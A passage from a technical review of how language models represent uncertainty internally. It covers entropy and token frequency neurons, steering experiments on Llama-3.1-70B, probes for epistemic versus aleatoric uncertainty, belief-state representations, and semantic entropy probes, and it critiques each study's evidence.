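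They also traced part of the neuron's input. Forcing the most important induction head to attend only to the first token of the text lowered the neuron's average activation during repetition from about 9 to about 4. Replacing the head's output with its average output during repetition, which erased information about the particular words, lowered the activation only to about 8. The neuron therefore seems to respond mostly to a general signal that the text is repeating. Adding the same average output during the first half of the passage had little effect, so other components probably have to be active as well.

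This signal is about how reliable the prediction is, but it doesn't measure entropy, since the neuron is highly active during repetition, when entropy is low. A search for neurons whose activation rises with output entropy could easily miss this one.

### Token frequency neurons and the uncertainty dimension

When the context gives little information about the next token, a model can predict something close to the unigram distribution, the overall frequency of each token in its training data. Stolfo and colleagues measured this in Pythia-410M, whose training corpus is public. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the unigram distribution and the model's output correlated at −0.63 with the output's entropy, so less confident predictions tended to be closer to the unigram distribution.

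Some neurons in the last layer control this distance. To find them, the researchers took the logarithm of each token's frequency and subtracted the mean, which gives a direction in logit space. Moving along this direction raises the logits of common tokens and lowers those of rare ones. They then replaced each neuron's activation with its average, as before, but undid the resulting change along the frequency direction. For the neurons they call token frequency neurons, undoing this change removed a substantial part of the replacement's effect on the loss.

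A token frequency neuron can raise entropy in some contexts and lower it in others. Neuron 417 in Pythia-410M's last layer usually raises entropy and moves the output closer to the unigram distribution. It does this by suppressing common tokens, which the model overpredicts on average. In doubled passages, however, preventing the neuron from exceeding its earlier average raised entropy, so its activation above that average had been lowering entropy.

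A few coordinates of the residual stream can also represent the fallback to token frequencies. In an informal experiment with a model of GPT-2 Small's size, coordinate 275 of 768 took on this role during the first 600 training steps. A hidden state that is nonzero only in that coordinate produces roughly the unigram distribution. Neurons that respond to ambiguous contexts can move the hidden state further along the coordinate, and neurons that detect a specific fact can move it back. Two other coordinates had related roles, one for the start of a document and one for the middle of a word. Coordinate 275 seems to have taken its role by chance, because the random starting weights gave the very common token "the" an extreme value there. The model's output layer also had no bias term. A bias could have stored the token frequencies directly and reduced the need to represent them in the residual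 stream.

### Entropy and surprise in Llama-3.1-70B

Entropy neurons act at the end of the computation, and the models above are small. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) looked for entropy much earlier in a larger model, the 80-layer Llama-3.1-70B. They wanted to know why post-trained models, which are trained further to act as assistants, have such low entropy on their own text. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct's median entropy was 0.02 nats when it wrote chat answers and 1.74 nats when it processed web pages.

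The texts in this comparison differ in format and subject as well as authorship, so the researchers also gave five post-trained models the same 20 questions and had each model process all the answers. Every model had lower average entropy on its own answers than on any other model's answers. The gap was close to zero for models with about 2 billion parameters and 0.1 to 0.4 nats for those with about 70 billion. OLMo-3 32B showed essentially no gap before post-training. After supervised fine-tuning, the gap appeared only in text marked as the assistant's turn, and further training extended it to other formats.

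To find out how hidden states reflect entropy, Asvin G. and Lindsey grouped them into bins by the entropy of the next-token distribution and averaged each bin. They did the same for surprise, which is −ln p, where p is the probability the model had given the latest token. A token with a probability of 0.5 has a surprise of 0.69 nats, and one with a probability of 0.01 has 4.6. Unlike entropy, surprise describes the token the model has just read rather than its next prediction. The two are closely related when a model samples its own text at temperature 1, because the expected surprise of a token then equals the entropy of the distribution it came from.

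At layer 21, the averages for both quantities formed ordered curves, with bins of similar values next to each other in activation space. The hidden states therefore contain information about entropy long before the output. But sorting and averaging would produce an ordered curve for anything that changes steadily with entropy, such as the position of a word in its sentence. Steering is a better test of whether the model uses the curve. If it does, moving the hidden state to the part of the curve for 0.9 nats should bring the output entropy close to 0.9 nats.

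| | Steering along the entropy curve | Steering along the surprise curve |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 4 to 20 | 0 to 39 |
| Strength, relative to the bin's distance from the mean | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Contexts | 8 chat, 8 web text | 10 at each of several starting entropies |
| Result | Output entropy moved by 0.04 nats (chat) and 0.06 nats (web) over a range of 0.93 nats | Output entropy moved by roughly the value of the bin |

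The fitted slopes for entropy were 0.011 on chat and 0.035 on web text. A direction that controlled entropy would have a slope close to 1. The chat result is the fairer test because the curve came from the model's own chat answers. Asvin G. and Lindsey conclude that output entropy depends substantially on the model's internal representation of surprise but not on its internal representation of entropy.

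But the two tests also differ in which layers were steered. Steering for entropy stopped at layer 20, leaving 59 layers that could undo the change, while steering for surprise continued to layer 39. A matched comparison would use the same layers and strengths for both, with random directions as a control. Without that control, general disruption could explain why steering towards high surprise raised entropy, but it is less likely to explain why steering towards low surprise lowered it.

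An experiment without steering supports the role of surprise. Asvin G. and Lindsey took a fixed context with output entropy H, appended one of 20 tokens of different probability, and measured the new entropy H′. If S is the surprise of the appended token, the results fit roughly

(H′ − H)/H ≈ a·(S − H)/H + β

A token that was more surprising than expected tended to raise next-token entropy, and a less surprising one tended to lower it. The sensitivity a was similar for the base model on web text and for the post-trained model on both web text and chats. The constant β was close to zero on web text but strongly negative in the chat format, where entropy dropped even after a token that was exactly as surprising as expected. So surprise explains only part of the low entropy in chats. Changing a token also changes the meaning of the text, so an unusual word may raise entropy because it leaves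 more possible continuations, whether or not the model computes its surprise.

### Different directions for the same quantity

The curves for the model's own answers were nearly orthogonal to the curves for other text. When Asvin G. and Lindsey compared the base model on web text with the post-trained model on its own answers, the cosine between corresponding points was near zero in all 80 layers. Differences in format and training could have caused this, so they kept the post-trained model and the chat format fixed and replaced only the assistant's answers with those of Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct. The two sets of curves were still nearly orthogonal.

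By contrast, the base and post-trained models had fairly similar curves when both processed web text. At layer 21, the cosines were between 0.33 and 0.74 for seven of the eight quantities tracked, which included averages of entropy and surprise over nearby tokens. The paper gives inconsistent figures for how well the curves keep their shape on the model's own text, measured by centred kernel alignment, a similarity score that ignores rotation and is 1 for identical shapes. The main text gives values of 0.2 to 0.5, but the appendix gives at least 0.79 for six of the eight quantities at layer 21. The appendix also gives slightly negative cosines instead of zero.

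The model may represent entropy separately for its own text and for other text. Alternatively, the averages may pick up different correlates of entropy. In a chat answer, high entropy may occur mostly where the model chooses how to begin a sentence, and on a web page mostly at names and numbers. Because the curves consist of averages, their directions would then differ even if they shared a smaller component for entropy. In either case, an entropy direction from web text may not work on a model's own answers, and a low cosine between entropy and another quantity means little if the two directions come from different kinds of text.

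A further experiment tested whether the model uses the curves when it describes its own text. The researchers sometimes wrote the opening of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct's answer themselves, then asked the model whether someone else had written it. They could reverse its verdict by replacing the stored attention data for the user's question with data from a related question. The part of this change along the directions of the entropy and surprise curves had no effect, and the rest reproduced the full effect. The question was about authorship, not confidence, but the result shows that a model can report on its own text without using these directions.

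### Removing an entropy axis from Pythia-410M

Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *Geometric Scaling of Bayesian Inference in LLMs*, tested an entropy direction in value vectors, the information that attention heads pass between positions, by deleting it. Their prompts contained up to eight labelled examples, such as "happy is positive", followed by a word to label. A simple statistical model gives the correct uncertainty for each prompt, and Pythia-410M's token entropy differed from this by an average of 0.44 bits.

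The entropy axis is the direction in which the value vectors varied most across 200 prompts, with its sign chosen so that higher values went with higher entropy. In the last layer, position along such an axis had a correlation of about 0.70 with the correct uncertainty. Shuffling the labels, which keeps the prompt length but removes the evidence, largely eliminated movement along the axis, so prompt length alone doesn't explain that movement. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, whose attention compresses the value vectors, the correlation was only 0.03.

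Agarwal and colleagues then removed the axis from five of Pythia-410M's 24 layers at once, using 300 other prompts. The correlation between the axis and the model's entropy fell from 0.27 to 0.07, but the error in the model's uncertainty estimates and their correlation with the correct uncertainty changed by less than 1%. Removing random axes left the entropy axis intact and slightly improved the estimates. Removing the entropy axis from single layers changed the model's behaviour only modestly, and not consistently more than removing a random axis did. They conclude that the axis is a trace of the computation and not the part that performs it.

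The evidence for this is limited. A correlation of 0.27 means the axis accounted for only about 7% of the variation in the model's entropy, so most of the information about entropy lay elsewhere before the operation. The operation is also designed to lower the correlation, since it sets the coordinate along the axis to zero. New probes on the altered vectors would have shown whether entropy could still be decoded from other directions. The experiment rules out this axis as a bottleneck, but a model could still depend on a representation of entropy spread over many directions.

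### Curvature

The measures so far treat each hidden state separately. King, Fedorenko and Hosseini (2026), in *Representational Curvature Modulates Behavioral Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, instead studied the path that the hidden states follow from one token to the next. If xₖ is the hidden state at position k, the step to the next token is vₖ = xₖ₊₁ − xₖ, and the curvature is the angle between successive steps:

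cₖ = arccos( vₖ₊₁·vₖ / (‖vₖ₊₁‖ ‖vₖ‖) )

The hypothesis is that a straighter path of hidden states is easier to extrapolate, so the next token should be easier to predict. King and colleagues measured the path's curvature as the angle between successive steps, averaged over three recent positions, and compared it with token entropy in GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B. The correlation was positive but peaked at only about 0.15, or about 2% of the variance, in the middle layers where the paths were straightest. The length of the hidden states and the size of the steps were weaker predictors at those layers. In Pythia-2.8B, the correlation between curvature and entropy appeared after about 0.7% of training and grew stronger.

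King and colleagues also changed the curvature directly by adding small vectors to the hidden state at a middle layer, each a fifth as long as the local step. They correlated the resulting changes in curvature and entropy over 300 vectors per token. The two changes were reliably related when the vectors lay along the recent path, most strongly in the plane of the last two steps, but not when the vectors came from the whole space, a random plane or the directions of greatest overall variation. The results were weighted so that each kind of vector changed the curvature by similar amounts, which rules out the size of the curvature change as the explanation for this difference. But adding a vector along the path also makes the hidden state more or less like those of neighbouring tokens, which could change the prediction even if curvature plays no role.

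In a final experiment, they trained small 12-layer GPT-2 models with a penalty on curvature. These models had slightly lower entropy than ordinary ones on all three test sets, at a similar validation loss. Rewarding curvature instead raised entropy on two of the three sets. The comparison included only sentences whose curvature changed in the intended direction under both kinds of training, so the effect on ordinary text may be even smaller. Curvature appears to be one of many influences on entropy, and to predict it far too weakly to be the model's representation of it.

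### Token entropy as a by-product

The experiments are consistent with token entropy being mostly a result of the output computation. Facts, grammar and repetition all contribute to the logits, which determine the entropy, so no component has to calculate it separately. Entropy neurons and token frequency neurons then adjust the distribution. A direction in an earlier layer can correlate with the eventual entropy because it reflects the same causes. In that case, steering along it would have little effect on the entropy.

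The model may still have internal information about its uncertainty. Neuron 2378 improves predictions because it fires in contexts where high confidence is risky, so some earlier computation must produce the signal that activates it. Surprise could be another source of information. To compute it exactly, the model would have to compare each new token with its earlier prediction, but it could also estimate from the text alone how unusual the token is. Both signals affect entropy without measuring it.

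The negative results do not rule out a representation of entropy that the model uses. The steering test on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct covered only layers 4 to 20, and the deletion test used a weak axis in a very small model. Stolfo and colleagues studied no model with more than 7 billion parameters, so it is unclear how much entropy neurons contribute in larger models.

For now, steering along an entropy curve is a poor way to test whether token entropy and stated confidence are separate, because it hardly changes the entropy. Stated confidence could stay the same even if it depended on entropy. Intervening on entropy neurons is a better test, since they change the entropy at a given position while leaving the ranking of the tokens almost intact.

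## Can activations tell missing knowledge from unpredictable text?

If a model has not learned which country Lake Vänern is in, its token entropy will be high after "Vänern is the largest lake in the country of". Its entropy will also be high after "Sweden has beautiful", where dozens of words would fit. Only the first case is epistemic uncertainty, although the entropy may be the same in both. Linear probes on the hidden state can often distinguish such cases, even among tokens of similar entropy. It is less clear whether they detect missing knowledge or only respond to places in a text where a single answer is right.

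### A larger model as the source of labels

Training such a probe requires labels, but nobody knows the true next-token distribution of ordinary text. *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, by Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues, uses a larger model as a stand-in for that distribution. They ran LLaMA 7B and LLaMA 65B on the same text and picked out tokens where the 7B model was uncertain. They labelled this uncertainty epistemic if the 65B model was almost certain of the next token, and "aleatoric-like" if the 65B model was about as uncertain. In a passage about Robert Oppenheimer, for example, LLaMA 7B was much less certain than LLaMA 30B about the first name of his supervisor, Max Born. The 7B model's three most likely predictions were "Max", "Arnold" and "Albert".

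The entropies of the two models are strongly correlated, so a probe could do well by reading only the small model's entropy. The researchers therefore trained separate probes for narrow bands of entropy, usually 2 to 3 bits, which is equivalent to a choice among four to eight equally likely tokens. Within the band, they labeled a token epistemic if the large model's entropy was below 0.2 bits and aleatoric-like if it was within 0.1 bits of the small model's. They discarded the tokens in between. The preceding token can also reveal the label, since entropy is usually high after a full stop, for example, so they balanced the two classes separately for each preceding token.

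For the LLaMA models, they used Wikipedia articles created after the training data ended, because a large model that had memorised a passage would predict every word with certainty. They then tested the same probes, without further training, on three other kinds of text. The table gives the AUROC of linear probes on a middle layer of the small model.

| Small model, labelling model | Wikipedia | Code | European Parliament | Stack Exchange | Entropy alone, Wikipedia |
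|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B, 30B | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.54 |
| LLaMA 7B, 65B | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.54 |
| Pythia-1.4B, 12B | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.59 |

The last column shows that the small model's entropy hardly predicts the label within a band, so the bands worked. As a tougher baseline, the researchers retrained LLaMA 7B's output layer to imitate the 65B model and used the resulting entropy to predict the label, which scored 0.66. A linear probe scored 0.88 on LLaMA 7B's last layer, compared with 0.93 in the middle. If the probes depended only on the next-token distribution, they should have worked best on the last layer.

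The bands hold entropy fixed but not the rest of the distribution. One distribution can be spread over surnames and another over adjectives, both with an entropy of 2.5 bits, and a probe could learn to tell surnames from adjectives.

Leaving out the intermediate tokens also made the task easier. When the researchers kept them and put the boundary at 1 bit, the AUROC for LLaMA 7B and 65B fell from 0.93 to 0.83. The classes are also very unequal in size in ordinary text, because a large model is rarely certain where a small one is not. A linear regression trained on unbalanced Wikipedia text found only 2% of the tokens for which the large model's entropy was below 1 bit, and it was right about 69% of the tokens it flagged. A small neural network found 14%. In a blog post on the paper, the researchers concede that the method still misses too many cases for practical use.

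### Shared ignorance and factual-looking tokens

A large model may be uncertain because it hasn't learned a fact, so its uncertainty doesn't prove that the text is unpredictable. Ahdritz and colleagues describe the aleatoric-like class as a catch-all, which also includes tokens where neither model has learned the relevant fact. One prompt in this class stops partway through the bracketed dates after the name Anastas Ngjela. Those dates are facts that LLaMA 30B probably hasn't learned. The models in each pair share most of their training data, which makes them more likely to lack the same facts.

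Memorisation causes errors in the other direction. The Oppenheimer passage quotes a professor who was glad the oral exam was over, and the large model was much more certain than the small one of several words in the quotation. Someone who had never read the quotation could not have known them, yet the method treats them like the supervisor's name. Recent articles reduce this problem but can still quote older texts.

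Using a larger labelling model made little difference. Probes trained on labels from LLaMA 30B scored 0.87 on labels from LLaMA 65B, compared with 0.88 for probes trained on the 65B labels. So the result doesn't depend on the quirks of one labelling model, though this comparison can't reveal knowledge gaps that the whole LLaMA family shares. The researchers also tried to write prompts whose type of uncertainty they knew in advance, such as "Stockholm is located in", which has one correct answer, and "Sweden is home to", which has many. They could not write a varied enough set, and the models did not behave as expected on the prompts they did write.

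Even with perfect labels, the probe might only learn which kinds of token are factual. Dates, names and technical terms usually have one right continuation, so a probe that recognised an upcoming date would often be correct. The preceding token alone is not enough for this, since a probe given only its initial embedding scored 0.54. But a probe can use more of the context from the first layer on, and in Pythia-1.4B the first layer already contained enough information for the task, before the model could have done much computation about its own knowledge.

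Early checkpoints of Pythia-1.4B support the same conclusion. A linear probe on the model's last layer after 9,000 of 143,000 training steps scored 0.91 on Wikipedia, compared with 0.86 for the finished model. On code, it scored only 0.57, compared with 0.75. A high score on Wikipedia therefore doesn't require a well-trained model, and some of the score probably comes from patterns specific to encyclopedia articles. Transfer to other texts is better evidence of a general signal, although code also has many places where only one token is correct.

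The result is still informative under this explanation. If a model spreads its probability over several dates, and its hidden state indicates that only one date can be right, together these suggest that the model doesn't know the date. But the hidden state may only be providing information about the type of text. To show that it also contains information about gaps in the model's knowledge, we would have to compare tokens of the same type and equal entropy, such as birth years, for people the model knows well and people it doesn't.

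### Does the model copy a hint?

Ahdritz and colleagues also devised the In-Context Learning Test, which needs no labels for training. It assumes that a hint should shift a model's prediction toward the hinted word if the model lacks a fact, but not if it has learned that several words are possible. The researchers complete the prompt with each of the model's most likely next tokens and put each completed sentence before the original prompt, as if it were a separate document. They then measure the entropy of the new prediction for each hint and keep the lowest value.

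The blog post illustrates the steps with made-up probabilities. Suppose a model completes "Vänern is the largest lake in" with probabilities of 0.4 each for Sweden and Norway and 0.2 for Europe, an entropy of 1.52 bits. After it reads "Vänern is the largest lake in Sweden", it gives Sweden 0.9 and the others 0.05 each, and the entropy falls to 0.57 bits. The hint about Norway makes Norway the likely answer and lowers the entropy in the same way, so the test doesn't depend on the hint being true. After the model reads "Sweden has beautiful landscapes", the entropy should stay high because "cities" and "people" are still good continuations of "Sweden has beautiful".

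To check that a transformer can learn this behaviour, the researchers trained one with about 100 million parameters on artificial questions with one-bit answers. The first bit of each question indicated whether its answer was chosen at random once and then fixed, or chosen at random again every time. Without a hint, the model gave each answer a probability of about one half for both types. With a hint, it adopted the given answer for questions with a fixed answer, even when the hint was wrong, and left its prediction unchanged for the others. A model can therefore have the same output distribution for two questions but respond differently to new evidence about them.

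The effect is weaker in real language models. For tokens on which LLaMA 7B had an entropy of 2 to 3 bits, the test predicted the labels from LLaMA 30B with an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.56 for entropy alone. With LLaMA 30B as the small model and 65B as the large one, the AUROC was 0.61. The test failed on Pythia, with scores of 0.53 to 0.54 on Wikipedia, because these models tend to repeat whatever is in the context. In a separate comparison on LLaMA 7B, removing the marker that separates the documents lowered the AUROC from 0.68 to 0.56, and replacing the likely candidates with random tokens lowered it to 0.61. Since random tokens still work to some extent, part of the score probably reflects how readily the model copies anything at that point in the text.

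This is evidence about what the model does, which the probe's score is not, but it doesn't show that the direction the probe found controls the copying. One could test that by steering along that direction and measuring whether the model becomes more likely to accept a hint.

### Two beliefs behind one distribution

The true next-token distribution of natural text is unknown, but researchers can generate artificial text from a process they know completely. They often use a hidden Markov model, which moves between hidden states and emits tokens with probabilities that depend on the state. An observer who knows the process but can't see its state can assign a probability to each state and update these probabilities by Bayes' rule after every token. Together, these probabilities are called the observer's belief state.

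Two different belief states can give the same next-token distribution. Suppose a machine picks a two-headed coin, a two-tailed coin or a fair coin, with the two trick coins equally likely, and then tosses it repeatedly. Its first token is "A" if it picked a trick coin and "B" if it picked the fair one, and each later token is the result of a toss. The belief state, which lists the probabilities of the three coins in that order, is (½, ½, 0) after "A" and (0, 0, 1) after "B". The probability of heads is 0.5 in both cases, so the token entropy is 0.69 nats. If the first toss is heads, the entropy of the next one falls to zero after "A" but stays at 0.69 nats after "B".

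The ensemble formula separates the two cases if the machine's possible states replace the models. After "A", all 0.69 nats come from disagreement between the possible states, while after "B", all 0.69 nats remain even when the state is known. A transformer trained on this machine can predict the first toss without distinguishing the two belief states, but it must distinguish them to predict later tosses. Only an experiment can show whether it stores the difference in the residual stream or looks back at the first token each time.

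*Beliefs in Feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) builds on a 2024 finding by Shai and colleagues that transformers represent the geometry of belief states in their activations. The new experiments use two machines, or "agents", that each receive the other's output as input. An observer of both could keep a single belief over all combinations of their hidden states. If each agent has three states and the second agent's last output has three possible values, this joint belief needs 3 × 3 × 3 − 1 = 26 dimensions. Ehrlich and colleagues prove that if the joint belief starts as a product of one belief about each agent, it remains a product. The observer can then store the two beliefs separately in (3 − 1) + (9 − 1) = 10 dimensions without losing information.

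Transformers trained on the agents' joint output learned the compact version. Linear probes on the last layer recovered the belief about each agent with an R² of at least 0.992, and the two beliefs lay in separate subspaces. Ehrlich and colleagues then replaced the part of the hidden state in one agent's subspace with the belief that a different sequence would have produced. This moved the model's next-token distribution about 98% of the way from the original to the one that Bayes' rule gives for the altered belief. Mixing the old and new beliefs produced intermediate predictions. However, not all the processes they tried responded this way.

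This is close to a double dissociation, because changing the belief about one agent left the belief about the other in place. It shows that a transformer can hold two uncertainties separately and use both. But the intervention was scored on next-token distributions, so it doesn't test whether the model distinguishes beliefs that give the same next-token distribution. The probes don't show this either. Each next-token probability is a weighted sum of the belief's entries, and if these sums determine the belief, a probe could recover it from the output distribution. A sharper test would use a process in which two beliefs give the same next-token distribution. Many different histories should lead to each belief, so that a probe could not succeed by recognising the last few tokens.

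The uncertainty in these experiments also differs from a language model's missing knowledge. A perfect predictor would still be unsure of the agents' hidden states, because the tokens so far don't reveal them. More context would reduce this uncertainty but more training would not, whereas more training would help a model recall a forgotten birth date. Evidence that transformers separate beliefs about hidden states makes it plausible that they could also represent gaps in their own knowledge, but predicting these artificial processes doesn't require them to.

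### Axes for different causes

A language model may be uncertain for more than two reasons. In *U-Space*, Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) built four axes, one each for ambiguity, missing information, conflicting evidence and general uncertainty. They worked with Gemma-4-31B, Qwen3.5-27B and Magistral Small, which are reasoning models that write out a chain of thought before they answer.

Braun and colleagues built the axes from word lists, without labelled examples of uncertainty. They took 61 words that express uncertainty from one published list and 348 that express certainty from another. A separate language model sorted both lists into the four categories by comparing each word with a one-line definition. It put "unclear" under ambiguity, "unknown" under missing information and "contradictory" under conflicting evidence. Some of its choices are odd, such as putting "bizarre" under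 ambiguity and "yep" among the certainty words for conflicting evidence.

The next step gives each word a direction at a middle-to-late layer. A method called the Jacobian lens measures how a small change in the hidden state at that layer affects the final layer, averaged over many ordinary texts. If J is the matrix of these average effects and w is the word's row in the model's output matrix (adjusted for the final normalisation), the word's direction is

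g = Jᵀw

Moving the hidden state along g makes the model more likely, on average, to write the word. The axis for a category is the average direction of its uncertainty words minus the average direction of its certainty words, with each average scaled to length 1. Braun and colleagues then adjust the four axes to be at right angles to each other. The cosines between the axes are therefore zero by construction and are not evidence of how the model separates the categories.

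Braun and colleagues validated the axes mainly by predicting errors on four benchmarks. For each answer, they combined the four axes into one number at the end of the chain of thought and multiplied it by the average token entropy. Because wrong answers tend to follow longer chains of thought, they compared only answers of similar length. The combined score had an AUROC of 0.684 for Gemma, 0.710 for Qwen and 0.683 for Magistral, compared with 0.661, 0.689 and 0.626 for entropy alone. So the axes contain some information about errors beyond token entropy. But the score merges all four axes, so the result would be the same if the categories were wrong and the axes jointly measured doubt in general.

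The score also doesn't depend on the model writing the listed words. Counting uncertainty words in the chain of thought gave an AUROC of only 0.521 to 0.586, and the full score still reached 0.686 on the 77% of Gemma's chains of thought that contained none of these words. But the axes could be measuring a tendency towards doubtful language that doesn't appear in the model's text.

The best evidence that activations distinguish causes of uncertainty comes from tests on Qwen3.5 with 12 pairs of prompts per category. The prompts in each pair were nearly identical, but only one contained the problem. In one pair, a shipping charge consists of freight, duty and handling, and the handling cost is either 85 pounds or "never recorded". In another, a ledger and an audited statement give either the same opening balance or different ones. None of the prompts used words such as "ambiguous" or "uncertain".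 For each category, Braun and colleagues averaged the difference in hidden states over the pairs and ranked vocabulary items by how close their directions were to that average. For ambiguity, "ambiguous" ranked second out of 248,320 items. For conflicting evidence, "controversial" ranked second and "contentious" fourth. For missing information, the top items included many words for "cannot" in several languages. The best match for each category had a cosine of 0.093 to 0.122, about 1.5 to 2 times that of random directions.

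The hidden states for these three categories came from the end of the chain of thought. By then, the model may have written that the handling cost is missing or that the two balances disagree, so the result could partly reflect its own words. The differences for general uncertainty came from the end of the prompt, before any reasoning, and pointed to "dubious" and "suspicious". Hidden states from that position would test the other three categories better. The directions for these three categories also overlapped, with cosines between 0.51 and 0.65, which suggests a large shared component for "something is wrong with this question" and a smaller one for the specific problem.

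Readings for individual tokens are harder to trust. The method removes the overall strength of the signal, then converts each token's position on the four axes into shares, so even a token with hardly any uncertainty gets a full set of shares. When Qwen3.5 wrote that Shakespeare never specifies Hamlet's handedness in the play, the reading was missing information at "specifies" but ambiguity at "play", where nothing is obviously ambiguous.

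Steering along the axes made the models' answers hesitant even on simple questions. This shows that the directions can affect the output, but we should expect that, because they were chosen for making words of doubt more likely. It would be more informative if steering along the missing-information axis produced requests for the missing value, and steering along the conflicting-evidence axis produced comparisons of sources.

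For now, the axes are best understood as directions for the vocabulary of uncertainty, which different causes activate to different degrees. Braun and colleagues ran a stricter test on emotions in Reddit comments. Among 1,262 negative comments, axes for anger, sadness and fear each identified their own emotion better than a general axis for negative feeling did, by 11 to 24 percentage points of AUROC. A comparable test for uncertainty would check whether each axis identifies its own cause among prompts that are all uncertain. Some prompts would also have to depend on facts that the model lacks, because in the shipping example the information is missing only from the question.

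## Can uncertainty about the meaning of an answer be read from one hidden state?

Semantic entropy measures how widely a model's answers differ in meaning, but computing it takes about ten sampled answers. Linear probes can predict fairly well from a single hidden state whether semantic entropy will be high or low, even before the model starts its answer. It is less clear whether this information is separate from token entropy, or whether the probes partly detect the kinds of question that have many possible answers.

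### How a semantic entropy probe works

Kossen and colleagues developed semantic entropy probes mainly to avoid the cost of sampling. Training one takes four steps:

1. For each question, generate one answer by always choosing the most likely next token, and save the hidden state at a chosen layer and token position.
2. Sample ten more answers at temperature 1, group them by meaning and compute the discrete version of semantic entropy.
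3. Find a threshold that divides the questions into those with high and those with low semantic entropy.
4. Fit a logistic regression that predicts "high" or "low" from the saved hidden state h.

For a new question, the probe needs only h:

probability of high semantic entropy = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

None of these steps uses the correct answer, so any suitable collection of questions can provide training data. Kossen and colleagues used 2,000 examples for short answers and 1,000 for long ones.

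The threshold γ in the third step makes each group as uniform as possible. It minimises

Σ (SE − mean of the low group)² + Σ (SE − mean of the high group)²

where the first sum runs over questions below γ and the second over the rest. Suppose six questions have semantic entropies of 0, 0, 0.3, 1.5, 1.8 and 2.3 nats. A threshold between 0.3 and 1.5 gives a total of 0.39. Moving it up to between 1.5 and 1.8 gives 1.66, and moving it down to between 0 and 0.3 gives 2.17, so the procedure chooses the gap in the middle. Dividing the questions into equal halves worked almost as well.

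Kossen and colleagues saved hidden states at two positions, the last token of the prompt and the last token of the answer. At the end of the prompt, the model is about to predict the first token of its answer. If the answer is a single word, the entropy of that prediction is close to the semantic entropy, so a probe can do well by approximating token entropy. At the end of the answer, the model mainly predicts that the text stops, so token entropy is much less useful. But attention can bring forward information about earlier predictions, and the answer itself is now part of the input.

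### Results for short answers

Kossen and colleagues tested short answers from Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-70B, Mistral-7B and Phi-3 Mini on four question sets: TriviaQA, SQuAD, NQ Open and the biomedical set BioASQ. Using the hidden state at the end of the answer, the probes predicted high or low semantic entropy with an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.95, depending on the model and dataset. Scores were slightly lower when the probes used the hidden state at the end of the prompt. They generally increased towards the later layers.

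Some of the highest scores are misleading. On BioASQ, the probes for Llama-2-7B did very well even in early layers, before the model could have done much to retrieve an answer. BioASQ is the only one of the four datasets with many yes/no questions. Answers to a yes/no question have only two likely meanings, which limits semantic entropy to about 0.69 nats, far below the usual maximum for ten samples. Kossen and colleagues think a probe could get a high AUROC on BioASQ just by recognising yes/no questions. The other datasets may have a milder version of this problem, since a question whose answer is a continent has fewer plausible answers than one whose answer is a surname. Testing the probe separately on each type of answer would show how much this matters.

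Kossen and colleagues controlled for the type of question by comparing the same questions with and without added context. TriviaQA includes passages in which the answer is easy to find, and the probe for Llama-2-7B was trained without them. Putting the passage before the question raised the model's accuracy from 26% to 78% and lowered its average semantic entropy from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's estimates of the probability of high semantic entropy, which had clustered around 0.9 without the passage, also fell. A probe that detected only the questions' topic or answer type would have given the same estimates in both conditions.

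However, a helpful passage also lowers token entropy at the start of the answer, so a probe for token entropy could pass this test. The passage makes the prompt longer too, so an irrelevant passage of the same length would have been a useful control, because semantic entropy and the probe's output should both stay high. The starting accuracy of 26% is also odd, because elsewhere the paper reports 64.8% for Llama-2-7B on TriviaQA without context, and it doesn't explain the difference.

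In *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) later found that probes trained on a small Qwen model (1.5 billion parameters) also recovered labels based on semantic entropy, with better results in deeper layers. The number of distinct meanings among the model's answers overlapped between the difficulty levels of the HotpotQA dataset, so those levels explain only part of the model's uncertainty. Difficulty could still be a confound, because the dataset's levels may not match which questions are hard for the model.

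### Long answers and the middle layers

Long answers are a better test than short ones of whether a probe detects more than token entropy. Suppose a model begins all its answers with "The capital of France is" and then chooses Paris or Lyon with equal probability. Its token entropy is zero at the first token, but its semantic entropy is 0.69 nats. A probe at the end of the prompt that only approximated the entropy of the next token would miss this uncertainty.

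Kossen and colleagues prompted Llama-2-70B and Llama-3-70B to answer in a complete sentence, which lengthened the answers from about 15 characters to about 100. The probes still predicted semantic entropy well at both positions, but their AUROC peaked in the middle layers more often than it did with short answers. Kossen and colleagues attribute this to the last layers mainly predicting the next token. In a long answer, the next token usually depends on grammar or wording and has little to do with the model's uncertainty about the fact.

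The peak in the middle layers is the best evidence in the study that hidden states contain something beyond the current token entropy. As with the probes of Ahdritz and colleagues, such a peak is hard to explain if the probe used only the next-token distribution.

But the peak has other possible explanations. In the example, the semantic entropy equals the token entropy at the word "Paris" or "Lyon", so the middle layers might contain a forecast of token entropy at a later position. They might also contain an estimate of how hard or obscure the question is. Either would help predict semantic entropy without representing the spread of meanings itself.

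The peak varied across the paper's experiments. For the comparison with accuracy probes, Kossen and colleagues chose groups of neighbouring layers with high AUROC. Even for long answers, the layers chosen for semantic entropy were at the end of both networks, 74 to 78 in Llama-2-70B and 76 to 80 in Llama-3-70B. They also made the task slightly easier for the Llama-2-70B probes by leaving out training questions between the 55th and 80th percentiles of semantic entropy.

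The study does not test whether the probe's direction differs from a direction for token entropy. It uses likelihood and the entropy over strings as baselines only for predicting wrong answers. An incremental R² test that starts from the token entropies along the answer would check whether the model encodes uncertainty about meaning separately from token entropy.

### Semantic entropy neurons

In the follow-up study *Semantic Entropy Neurons*, Han, Kossen and colleagues tested how much of the hidden state a probe needs. They trained linear probes with an L1 penalty, which adds λΣ|wᵢ| to the training loss and sets many of the weights wᵢ to exactly zero. A larger λ sets more of them to zero. The "neurons" in the title are the hidden-state coordinates with nonzero weights. A very small set of these coordinates predicted semantic entropy as well as the full hidden state did.

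These are coordinates that are useful to a probe, and they differ from the similarly named last-layer entropy neurons that Stolfo and colleagues studied. An L1 penalty tends to keep one of several strongly correlated coordinates and drop the others, so a small set can be enough for prediction even if the information is spread widely.

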